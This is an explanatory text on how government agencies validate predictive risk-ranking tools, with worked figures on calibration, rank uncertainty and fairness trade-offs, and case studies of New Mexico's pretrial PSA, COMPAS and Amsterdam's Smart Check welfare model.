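The weakest acceptable test uses held-out data, meaning records that were not used to develop the model. *What is Validation?*, a guide from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, gives the example of a developer who has data on 1,000 past defendants and randomly picks 500 to develop the model, keeping the other 500 to test it. The developer can also divide the data into several parts, test on each in turn and average the results. Either method exposes a model that has merely memorised its data. But the test data come from the same years, offices and recording habits as the development data, so a quirk in the records that helped the model during development will also help it in the test. The test is easier still if the same person or building appears in both sets of data.

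*Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences* (2025) shows why even this kind of test needs more than one figure. The study followed 59,676 people in Sweden, of whom 31% were reconvicted of any offence and 7% of a violent one. In its internal tests, the AUC for general reoffending was 0.75 at the start of a sentence but 0.67 among people who had gone 36 months without an offence. A probation service that reviews its clients every year would rely on the weaker ranking for the people it had supervised longest.

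A test on a later period comes closer to real use, because an agency always applies a model to the future. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* (2026) describes such a test of FoVOx, a tool that predicts violent reoffending by people whom courts have sentenced to forensic psychiatric care. The AUC was 0.69 at 12 months and 0.71 at 24 months. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* also gives the two standard figures for calibration, which come from fitting

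log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk.

Perfect calibration means an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A negative intercept means the predictions are too high overall, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme, with high risks overstated and low risks understated. FoVOx had an intercept of −0.26 and a slope of 0.83 at 12 months, and 0.20 and 0.95 at 24 months, so its two-year percentages are more trustworthy than its one-year ones. The Brier scores were 0.061 and 0.101, which the study treats as acceptable. But if 7% of a group reoffended, predicting 7% for everyone would score 0.065, so whether 0.061 is a good score depends on the group's reoffending rate.

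Cases from a later period can also be unusual. Sacramento County Probation (2022) validated its pretrial tool on cases from the pandemic, when arrest patterns changed and some people left booking without an assessment. It judged that its sample was very likely different from the one it would have had without the pandemic.

Testing in another place or population is more demanding. The Bureau of Justice Assistance warns that an agency may misuse a tool if the developer built it on a very different group of people. *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide* (Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool built on Swedish population registers on people who came to a large English hospital after harming themselves. Recalibration can correct wrong percentages by adjusting them to local rates, but if it only shifts or stretches the scores, the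 order of the cases stays the same.

The most realistic test is a silent trial, in which the agency runs the finished model on live cases and records the scores without showing them to decision-makers. Analysts later compare the scores with the outcomes, which the scores can't have influenced because no official saw them. A silent trial also exposes problems with live data, which are usually less tidy than historical data. For example, a field that is complete in the archive may still be empty when a hotline worker needs it.

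A silent trial has drawbacks. The agency must wait for outcomes to occur, and it will never learn some of them. In the SaFETy study, which followed patients forward in time, the researchers could establish the outcome for only 1,122 of 1,506 participants. A silent trial also doesn't solve the selective labels problem, and it raises an ethical problem when the hotline is about to turn away a child with a very high score. The agency should decide before the trial whether anyone may disclose a score to the staff handling the case, and count the cases in which this happens.

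### A statewide test in New Mexico

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points checklist that judges in several US states use before trial. It scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of new criminal activity, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violence. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) set out to test the PSA across New Mexico. They received 53,268 cases but could use only 10,872 (20.4%), from two of six judicial districts, because jail records elsewhere were too unreliable. Release logs were missing for at least 40.5% of cases, and many of the others were handwritten or badly scanned.

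| Outcome | AUC | Rate at lowest score | Rate at highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court | 0.713 | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| New criminal activity | 0.678 | 8.0% | 40.4% |
| New violent activity | 0.584 | 4.7% (no flag) | 12.7% (flag) |

The court-appearance score has an AUC just above 0.71, the threshold for "good" in a benchmark that Severson and colleagues take from earlier research. About half of the defendants who scored 5 or 6 missed court, but about two thirds of all defendants who missed court had lower scores. The violence flag had a precision of 12.7%, and the published rates imply a recall of about 28%.

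Another statistic in the report makes the flag look much better. After adjusting for supervision, time at risk and other factors, the researchers found that a flag was associated with 64% lower odds of avoiding violent activity, which they describe as the strongest of the three associations. But the flag has only one step, from no to yes, while the court-appearance score has five, over which the odds of appearing fall by about 76%. The 64% figure is accurate, but a judge who heard only that figure would badly overrate the flag.

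The PSA doesn't give each defendant a percentage, so there is no predicted risk to check for calibration in the strict sense. A court can instead publish the observed rate at each score, as in New Mexico, where the rates of missed court and new criminal activity rose with each step up in score. These rates don't transfer reliably from one court to another. The AUC for court appearance was almost identical in the two districts, at 0.704 and 0.700, but 35% of defendants missed court in the first and 21% in the second. Average scores were somewhat higher in the first district, which might explain four of those 14 percentage points. Most of the gap remains, so the same score probably means a higher risk in the first district than in the second. An agency that checked only the AUC would have concluded that the tool worked equally well in both.

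The researchers say that they restricted the sample to defendants released before trial, but their own summary shows only 83.4% as released. If the rest were in jail, they had little chance to miss court or commit a new offence, and the true failure rates are higher than the reported ones. Data on race and ethnicity were missing for 64.6% of the sample, which ruled out any useful test by racial or ethnic group. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), which tested the same tool on 4,570 cases in South Dakota, did run its models by race and gender.

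Severson and colleagues recommend that New Mexico keep using the PSA, with better records, regular retesting and clearer warnings about the violence predictions. That seems reasonable for the court-appearance score. It is less clear how a judge should use the violence flag, which is wrong seven times out of eight and misses most of the violence.

### Comparison with staff and with a simple rule

All of these figures describe a ranking on its own. A silent trial also allows a comparison with the inspectors who already choose the cases, because the inspectors and the model each produce a list from the same buildings.

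Suppose the model and the inspectors each list 500 buildings, with 300 on both lists, and the city inspects all 700. It finds 80 hazards among the shared buildings, 40 among the 200 that only the model chose, and 30 among the 200 that only the inspectors chose. The model's list therefore contains 120 hazards and the inspectors' list 110. The shared buildings add equally to both totals, so the comparison depends on the other 400 visits. On those, the model's lead of 10 hazards has a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 25, so the city can't yet conclude that the model is better. It would need several hundred more visits or a much larger lead.

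The second comparison is with a rule so simple that it costs almost nothing, such as visiting the oldest buildings with an unresolved complaint first. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, made this comparison famous. They found that a formula with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS with its 137. The inputs were age and the number of previous convictions, and the full COMPAS score was right 65.4% of the time, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* They also asked 400 people online to read short descriptions of 50 real defendants each and predict who would reoffend. The participants were right 62% of the time on average. (The separate dispute over whether COMPAS treated Black and White defendants fairly used the same Florida data.)

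The main reply, by Lin and colleagues, repeated the experiment and got almost the same result, with 64% accuracy for people and 65% for COMPAS. The original participants had seen only five facts about each defendant and, unlike judges, had learned after every answer whether they were right. The researchers then added three more datasets, withheld the feedback from some participants and gave some of them ten more facts. On violent re-arrest, COMPAS scored 89%, while people scored 83% with feedback and 60% without it. People did worse without feedback because they kept overestimating the risk, even though the instructions repeatedly stated the base rate.

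That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because predicting "no" for everyone would also score 89%. The ranking results are better evidence. In one dataset, where 9% of people returned to prison, participants who saw the longer descriptions and got no feedback put 58% of the eventual returners in the riskier half of their list, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An established tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, put 74% there, and a statistical model fitted by the researchers put 80%. Statistical tools therefore appear to rank people better than unaided laypeople when the information is rich and the outcome is rare, as it often is in government. However, the participants were online workers, so the experiment can't show how experienced judges or probation officers would have done.

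The reply also does little to weaken the case for simple formulas. In the original data, the researchers' own model with five inputs scored 68%, slightly above COMPAS. More inputs did improve the ranking in the two datasets that had them, although plain accuracy did not show it. Some researchers therefore choose to build simple rules. *Psychological AI* describes select-regress-and-round, a method for predicting whether defendants will appear in court. It keeps a few useful factors and rounds their weights so that the result is easy to add up. If such a rule finds 115 hazards where a complex model finds 120, the city must decide whether finding five more hazards justifies a contract, a data team and a score that nobody can check by hand.

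### How the costs of errors set the cut-off

No fixed AUC or precision makes a ranking good enough. The accuracy required depends partly on how common the outcome is. The Bureau of Justice Assistance gives the example of a guide to choosing seeds that is right half the time. If only 10% of all seeds can grow, the seeds it picks are five times as likely to grow as seeds chosen at random. The required accuracy also depends on how bad each kind of error is.

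Let C₁ be the cost of a false positive and C₂ the cost of a false negative. If an agency acts on a case with risk p, it expects to waste (1 − p) × C₁. If it does nothing, it expects to lose p × C₂. It should therefore act when

p > C₁ ÷ (C₁ + C₂).

If the city thinks missing a serious fire hazard is 19 times as bad as a needless visit, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. If a court thinks detaining a harmless person is as bad as releasing someone who reoffends, its cut-off is 50%. If it thinks needless detention is ten times as bad, the cut-off is about 91%, and hardly any score in the New Mexico data would justify detention. The formula assumes that acting prevents all of the harm. If acting prevents only half, C₂ should be half as large, which raises the cut-off.

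The formula also shows why calibration matters so much when an official acts on a single number. A cut-off of 5% doesn't work as intended unless about 5% of the cases given that score turn out to have the predicted outcome. An agency that only works down a list until its inspectors run out of time can tolerate poor calibration, as long as the order is right.

Such an agency has still chosen how many false alarms to accept for each additional real case, whether or not anyone discussed it. The city's top 500 buildings have an average risk of 24%, but the last few on the list have less, say 8%. If the city visits those and stops there, it accepts 11 to 12 needless visits to find one more hazard, but not more. In New Mexico, a judge who detained everyone with a violence flag would hold about seven people who would not have faced a new violent charge for each one who would, if detained defendants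 resemble the released ones in the study. A legislature or a court can debate the choice when it is stated this way, which it cannot do with an AUC of 0.584.

The public may well want fewer errors than any available tool can offer. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism prediction but accept even fewer errors* compared survey answers with the measured performance of such systems. The 1,325 respondents who judged reoffending tools tended to think them more accurate than they are, and would accept even fewer errors than they believed the tools made. An agency that wants informed consent to its cut-off should therefore publish how many people it expects to flag needlessly and how many harms it expects to miss.

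## How certain is a case's place in the ranking?

Precision, AUC and calibration describe a ranking as a whole. An inspector working down the list assumes that the building in position 480 belongs ahead of the one in position 520, but you can't confirm that from these measures. Sorting unequal scores produces an exact order even when the differences between them are tiny.

Suppose the city has one visit left and must choose between two buildings, scored 24.1% and 23.9%. Each score has a standard error of 2 percentage points, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The scores differ by 0.2 points, and the standard error of that difference is √(2² + 2²), or 2.83 points. The first building's lead is 0.07 standard errors, so the probability that the two are in the wrong order is about 47%, and choosing by score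 is little better than tossing a coin. The scores would need to be at least 5.5 points apart for the city to be 95% confident that the true values differ.

### From scores to ranks

A case's true rank is one plus the number of cases with a higher true risk. In symbols, with θ for true risk,

Rⱼ = 1 + number of cases k with θₖ > θⱼ.

The city has only estimates of θ, so its ranks are estimates too. Ties also need a rule. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024), which documents free software for this kind of analysis, shows that tied cases can share the best available rank, the worst, or anything in between. If 40 buildings share the score at position 500 and nobody has chosen a rule, the order of rows in a database may determine which ones get a visit.

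Analysts can measure the uncertainty in a building's rank by resampling. They draw a new set of past cases at random from the original data, allowing repeats, then refit the model, rescore all 10,000 buildings and record each building's rank. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of a building's ranks gives an interval, and the share of rounds in which it ranks in the top 500 estimates the probability that it belongs above the cut-off. A building that makes the top 500 in 980 rounds is a safe choice, but if it does so in only 520, its selection depends largely on which records were used to train the model.

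Goldstein and Spiegelhalter, in *League tables and their limitations* (1996), used intervals of this kind in the British debate over published rankings of schools and hospitals. They simulated many plausible sets of results and ranked each set. For teenage conception rates in Scottish health board areas, the intervals were so wide that the firmest conclusions were of the kind "in the lower half". They also reanalysed exam results from 325 schools and colleges, adjusted for pupils' earlier grades. In about two thirds of all pairs, the data could not separate the two institutions. They advised using such rankings to screen for extreme cases that deserve a closer look, not to judge single institutions.

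Simple resampling has a flaw, however, when many cases have nearly the same true value. Imagine 1,000 buildings with almost identical risks, one of them slightly riskier than the rest. If that building's estimated score happens to fall in the middle of the group, resampling will give it an interval from about 83rd to 917th, which excludes its true rank of 1. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) show in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* that with more than two cases, the method's intervals do not achieve their stated confidence level.

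Mogstad and colleagues instead compare cases in pairs. To find the interval for one case's rank, the analyst calculates its difference from every other case, with margins wide enough to cover all of those differences at once. If *a* cases are clearly higher and *b* are clearly lower, out of *p* in all, the interval runs from *a* + 1 to *p* − *b*. Their example ranks five American commuting zones by how well children from poor families do as adults.

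| Zone | Estimate | Standard error | Estimated rank | 95% interval for rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2 | 2–4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 3 | 2–4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 4 | 2–5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 5 | 4–5 |

Of the five zones, Linton is clearly above Trenton and Albany is clearly below it, so Trenton could rank anywhere from second to fourth. An agency with a cut-off can use the same method to find how many cases could belong in the top group. Here, four of the five zones could be in the top two.

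A longer list makes the intervals wider, because the margins have to cover more comparisons. With standard errors of 2 points, distinguishing between two buildings requires a gap of 5.5 points. Distinguishing one building from all 9,999 others requires a gap of about 13 points under a simple and cautious correction. Rankings of smaller units are also less certain, because each unit has less data. Mogstad and colleagues found that the ranking of the 50 most populous commuting zones was informative, but rankings of all zones, of counties and of census tracts were much less so.

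A trial in Seattle and the surrounding county helped low-income families move to "high upward-mobility" tracts, defined as those whose estimated mobility was in the county's top third. Mogstad and colleagues show that a tract's place in that third may reflect only statistical noise. The chosen tracts could still be better on average than the rest, which may be enough for a housing programme but would not be enough to justify a sanction against one particular tract.

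Rank intervals cover only the uncertainty that comes from limited data. If the city's model predicts complaints when the city cares about fires, more data will narrow the intervals around the wrong ranks. The intervals also miss some of the uncertainty about individuals. A school can be ranked on hundreds of its own exam results, but a defendant awaiting trial has a single outcome that hasn't happened yet, so the model estimates the rate among people with the same recorded facts. The interval around that estimate doesn't account for facts missing from the defendant's file.

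### When two officials fill in the same form

Even a fixed formula gives the same case different scores if staff enter different facts. Many inputs involve judgement, such as whether a parent cooperates or whether an exit counts as blocked. An agency can check how consistent the scores are by having two people score the same files independently.

The usual statistic for yes-or-no answers and categories is Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

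κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two inspectors each check 100 buildings for blocked exits. Both answer yes for 5 buildings and no for 85. They disagree on the other 10, where each inspector alone answers yes for 5. They agree on 90% of the buildings, but because each answers yes for only 10%, chance would give 82% agreement (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With only 100 buildings, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. If each inspector had answered yes for half the buildings, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8, so comparing kappas between rare and common findings is risky.

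Kappa for a single question does not tell the city how much its list would change. For that, analysts should run both inspectors' answers through the model and count the buildings that cross the cut-off. If a blocked exit adds 6 points to a score, one inspector's different answer moves a building further than the 2-point standard error does. (The same check works for a language model run twice on one file.)

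Disagreement also tends to matter most for cases near the cutoff. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) reports low agreement between reviewers of research proposals, particularly for proposals near the line between funding and rejection. Grant reviewers judge quality rather than danger, but they have the same difficulty separating similar cases at a fixed line.

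A case's place in the ranking can also depend on when it was last assessed. In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to rate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Singh and Castillo (2026) report in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* that staff are supposed to repeat the assessment every six months, but that most prisoners' records have longer gaps. Of the tool's 43 factors, 23 can change over time, so two prisoners with the same current circumstances may have different scores if staff updated one file more recently.

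### Equally accurate models, different people

The two-input formula described in the previous section matched COMPAS in overall accuracy, but two equally accurate tools can still flag different people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Some people's results therefore depend on which of several equally accurate models the developer happened to choose.

When two yes-or-no models disagree about a case, one of them must be wrong, so the share of cases they disagree on cannexceed the sum of their error rates. If one model is wrong on 30% of people and the other on 31%, they could in theory disagree on up to 61%.

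In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) used the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute to find how much predictions could differ between models of similar accuracy. In the worst case they found, switching from the best model to one only 1% less accurate reversed the predictions for more than 17% of people. When they considered all the models within that margin, 44% of people could get a different prediction from at least one of them than from the best model.

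Singh and Castillo's results are more reassuring. They assembled records of 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019 and built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. They compared the models' predictions for 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, any two models agreed about 91% of people, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70%, even though the weights on individual factors varied a lot. Most disagreements concerned people close to the cut-off.

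The remaining 30% or so is not directly comparable with the 44% from Florida. Marx and colleagues searched for any model that would reverse a person's prediction, whereas Singh and Castillo counted reversals only within the set of models their own procedure had produced. Singh and Castillo note that they have not established whether some other acceptable model could change a given person's result. They also required every model to raise the score when an adverse factor was present and to keep error rates similar across groups, which may have made the models more alike. If so, developers may be able to leave less to chance by adding reasonable constraints of this kind.

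Both studies count yes-or-no predictions, but many officials see a percentage. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) therefore proposes reporting the range of risk estimates that models with nearly equal performance give the same person, and shows that this range can be wide. It would help an official who sees "24%" to know that equally accurate models give estimates from 15% to 35%. Indices that add up weighted indicators have a similar problem, because another defensible set of weights can reorder the list.

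### Small differences, large consequences

Categories turn small differences between scores into large differences in treatment. Suppose the city draws the line between high and medium risk at 24%. The two buildings from the start of this section, scored 24.1% and 23.9%, then fall into different categories, although each has close to an even chance of belonging in the other category. If the city serves its highest category first, as the agency in the earlier example does, the building scored 24.1% is certain of a visit and the other has a 50% chance.

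The probability that a case is on the right side of the cut-off rises quickly with the distance of its score from the cut-off. With a standard error of 2 points and a cut-off of 24%, a building scored 26% has an 84% chance of a true risk above the cut-off, and one scored 28% has a 98% chance. Serious uncertainty is therefore concentrated near the cut-off, and the main remedies differ in how they treat the cases there.

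### What to do near the cut-off

The simplest remedy is to publish an interval with each score or rank. Officials can then see which differences to ignore, but they still have to choose 500 buildings, and intervals are easy to misread. If two buildings score 24% and 30%, each with a standard error of 2 points, their ordinary 95% intervals overlap even though the difference between them is statistically significant. For comparing pairs, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter used narrower intervals, designed so that two institutions differ significantly only if their intervals do not overlap. When the standard errors are equal, these intervals extend about 1.4 standard errors on each side instead of about 2.

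Broad bands discourage officials from treating a case ranked 480th as meaningfully different from one ranked 520th. They also discard information, since a building at 25% and one at 60% may both appear as "high". Cases just either side of a band's edge still get different labels despite having similar estimated risks. Using fewer bands reduces the number of edges but gives the same treatment to more cases with different risks.

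An agency can instead draw lots among the borderline cases it cannot separate. Heyard and colleagues describe a version for Swiss research grants. Their statistical model estimates each proposal's rank with an interval, and proposals whose intervals overlap the provisional funding line go into a lottery. In the city, 420 buildings might clearly belong on the list, and a lottery among another 200 would fill the remaining 80 visits, giving each of those buildings a 40% chance.

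Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue for lotteries on grounds of fairness. Following the philosopher John Broome, they hold that a person with a slightly weaker claim to a scarce good should have some chance of getting it. The argument is stronger when several agencies use similar models, because the same people may otherwise lose every time. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a lottery might give a medicine to someone with a trivial need instead of someone who would die without it. Jain and colleagues accept that very strong and very weak claims can be left out of the lottery.

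They used Swiss unemployment records from 2003 to test how much a partial lottery would weaken targeting, simulating a programme that gave job-search help to a quarter of people. They trained 11 models, each on a random half of the training data. Anyone whom all 11 models placed in the top quarter got help. A lottery allocated the remaining places, weighted by how many models had placed each person in the top quarter. With one type of model, the lottery decided 32% of places, and the share of recipients who would have stayed unemployed for at least a year fell from 64.3% to 64.1%. With a less stable type, it decided 74% of places, and the share fell from 62.9% to 61.5%. The declines were small because the models could barely distinguish between people near the cut-off.

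Public acceptance is a harder problem, since many people dislike governments drawing lots, even when a strict ranking would be nearly as arbitrary. Jain and colleagues also exclude criminal justice, where a court owes each defendant a judgement on their own case and is not allocating a scarce good.

For decisions that punish, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score from any of the equally accurate models, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. In their test, this rule wrongly flagged 27.8% of people who did not reoffend, compared with 43.0% under a typical single model. It missed 31.1% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17.0%. Among the 1,881 people released in 2019, that means about 200 fewer people wrongly flagged and nearly 80 more reoffenders missed. Singh and Castillo acknowledge this harm to public safety, but note that the tool now in use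 misses far more. Part of the effect may come from flagging fewer people, which a higher cut-off on one model would also do. Unlike a higher cut-off, the rule also ensures that nobody is flagged because of an arbitrary choice between models.

When borderline cases get a fuller review, the reviewer can find facts that would settle the matter. A second inspector could look at the exit, or a caseworker could telephone the school. The wider the borderline zone, the more work this creates. If Catalonia had reviewed everyone about whom the 78 models disagreed, staff would have had around 560 extra cases among the 2019 releases. The reviewer also needs new facts, not just another reading of the same file, because Heyard and colleagues found that reviewers agree least on borderline cases. If an important fact never reached the file, the model may place a case far below the cut-off with a narrow interval,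 and a review limited to borderline cases will miss it. Finding such errors takes the random checks of unflagged cases described earlier.

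## Who bears the errors?

A ranking with good overall precision can still make mistakes that mostly harm one group. To check for this, analysts make a separate table of flagged and unflagged cases for each group and compare precision, recall and the false positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the outcome that the ranking flags, for example the chance that a person who would do no harm gets flagged.

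Analysts can calculate precision for each group from the flagged cases alone. For recall and the false positive rate, they also need to know what happened in the unflagged cases, so the selective labels problem applies to each group as well. A random check large enough to estimate these rates for a whole city may include too few cases from one district to estimate them there.

### Why the tests conflict

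Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these figures constrain each other. If p is a group's base rate, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall.

Suppose a ranking has a precision of 60% and a recall of 60% in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the outcome is twice as common in the first group.

| | First group | Second group |
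|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 15% |
| People with the outcome | 300 | 150 |
| Correctly flagged (60% recall) | 180 | 90 |
| Wrongly flagged (60% precision) | 120 | 60 |
| People without the outcome | 700 | 850 |
| False positive rate | 120 ÷ 700 = 17% | 60 ÷ 850 = 7% |

Harmless people in the first group are flagged at more than twice the rate of harmless people in the second, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the ranking finds the same share of the harm in each.

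The agency could equalise the false positive rates by flagging more harmless people in the second group. At a rate of 17%, it would wrongly flag about 146 of them, and precision in that group would fall to 38%. Or it could flag fewer people in the first group. If precision stayed at 60%, recall in that group would fall to about 25%, so the ranking would miss three quarters of the harm. As long as the base rates differ and the ranking flags some people wrongly, the agency can't equalise precision, recall and the false positive rate all at once.

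Calibration within each group doesn't guarantee equal precision either. If one group's flagged members score further above the cut-off on average, its flags will be correct more often.

### The COMPAS dispute

This result came out of an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. After analysing scores from Broward County, Florida, the news organisation ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. As Chouldechova recounts, ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a high-risk rating. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely to have a low-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Other researchers found that the scores were calibrated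 by race, meaning that a given score corresponded to a similar rate of reoffending in each group.

Both sides' figures were correct. Among the 6,150 defendants in Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. Even if COMPAS had had equal precision and equal recall for both groups, this difference in reoffending would have made the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. COMPAS also had higher recall for Black defendants, which widened the gap. The gap remained at the higher cut-off preferred by some critics, who said that ProPublica had set its cut-off too low.

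So Northpointe could not have equalised the error rates while keeping precision equal, but that doesn't make the gap acceptable. Chouldechova works out the consequences of a policy that gives everyone above the cut-off a harsher penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average penalties differ by the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag adds 30 days in jail and the false positive rates are 17% and 7%, people in the first group who would not reoffend spend three more days in jail on average than those in the second.

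The formula also uses recorded base rates, whether or not they match actual offending. In the earlier example of two districts, the same share of residents offended in each, but police arrested twice as many in one. A test against arrests would show a conflict between the criteria caused entirely by the difference in policing. The Broward County figures count recorded reoffending too, so nobody can tell from them how much of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from differences in actual reoffending.

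### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew about these problems when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The city's caseworkers review each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished reporting by three news organisations. The city wanted a model to take over the first screening so that investigators could examine fewer applications and find errors in a larger share of them.

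The designers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 features, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged those scoring above 0.56. The city also agreed to unusual scrutiny. Because of privacy law, it could not hand over individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

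| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |

Dutch applicants do worse on the second measure and non-Dutch applicants on the other three. The percentages imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants in these data merited investigation, so the model could not have treated both groups equally on all four measures. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

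In 2022 the city tried the model on recent applications and had staff re-investigate the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. Unlike the model, the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

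To correct the model, data scientists reweighted the training cases. Among applicants who had merited investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and they did the reverse among those who had not. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and suspicion in the training data. The model then wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and full-time parents fared worse relative to other applicants than before.

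The city then ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model in mid-2023. The model flagged more people than the city had hoped, and it was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that merited investigation. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off was too low, since more than half of the training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A low cut-off would explain the extra flags but not why the bias changed direction.

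Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The women's rate is 22% higher, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 5 percentage points. A pilot of this size could detect an error rate twice as high, but could not reliably detect one a fifth higher.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not definitely say the model was not discriminating, and he wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

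In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications are fraudulent. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that stopping was also a choice, because it returned applicants to caseworkers whose own bias the city had measured. He is right that the model should be compared with the caseworkers, but the pilot gave the city no evidence that the model was better.

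The public record is less informative than the journalists' account. The City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch algorithm register, lists the model as out of use. The entry was last changed in September 2025 but includes no results from the pilot. It still contains the pre-pilot findings that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process and judged applications better than staff.

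### Leaving out the protected attribute

Smart Check did not use gender, nationality or age, and its designers avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. The original model still wrongly flagged non-Western applicants at almost twice the rate of Western applicants. The hospital program described earlier did not use race either.

Suppose a model uses only whether an applicant has moved in the past year, and 40% of one group has moved compared with 10% of another. If the model flags everyone who has moved, it flags members of the first group at four times the rate of the second, even though it has no data on who belongs to which group. Neighbourhood and income, which a Dutch probation tool discussed later uses, can have the same effect. A combination of 15 harmless-looking features may identify a group more closely than any one of them does. If caseworkers used to misjudge that group,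 the model can learn their mistakes through those features.

If an agency removes the attribute from its records, bias becomes harder to find. Amsterdam needed applicants' nationality both to discover the bias and to reweight the data. Many agencies don't hold such information, and the New Mexico study of pretrial scores had no race or ethnicity data for most of its sample. According to *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tests its models using nationality in place of ethnicity, reported illness in place of disability, and relationship status in place of marital status. In a test by nationality, British citizens from ethnic minorities count as UK nationals, so the average for UK nationals may hide unfair treatment of them.

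An agency could ask a sample of people for the missing details or have another public body match its records. Both options intrude on privacy, and people who fear an investigation may decline to answer. Small groups are also harder to test. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women. Testing for this would require data on enough migrant women, and dividing the group further leaves fewer people in each part.

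### Fairness tests for Universal Credit

DWP uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. New claimants can receive these advances before their first payment. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but the department had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and the department promised to publish its analyses, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. A senior official told MPs that analysts from outside the teams running the system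 would oversee the work, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias DWP tells concerned MPs*.

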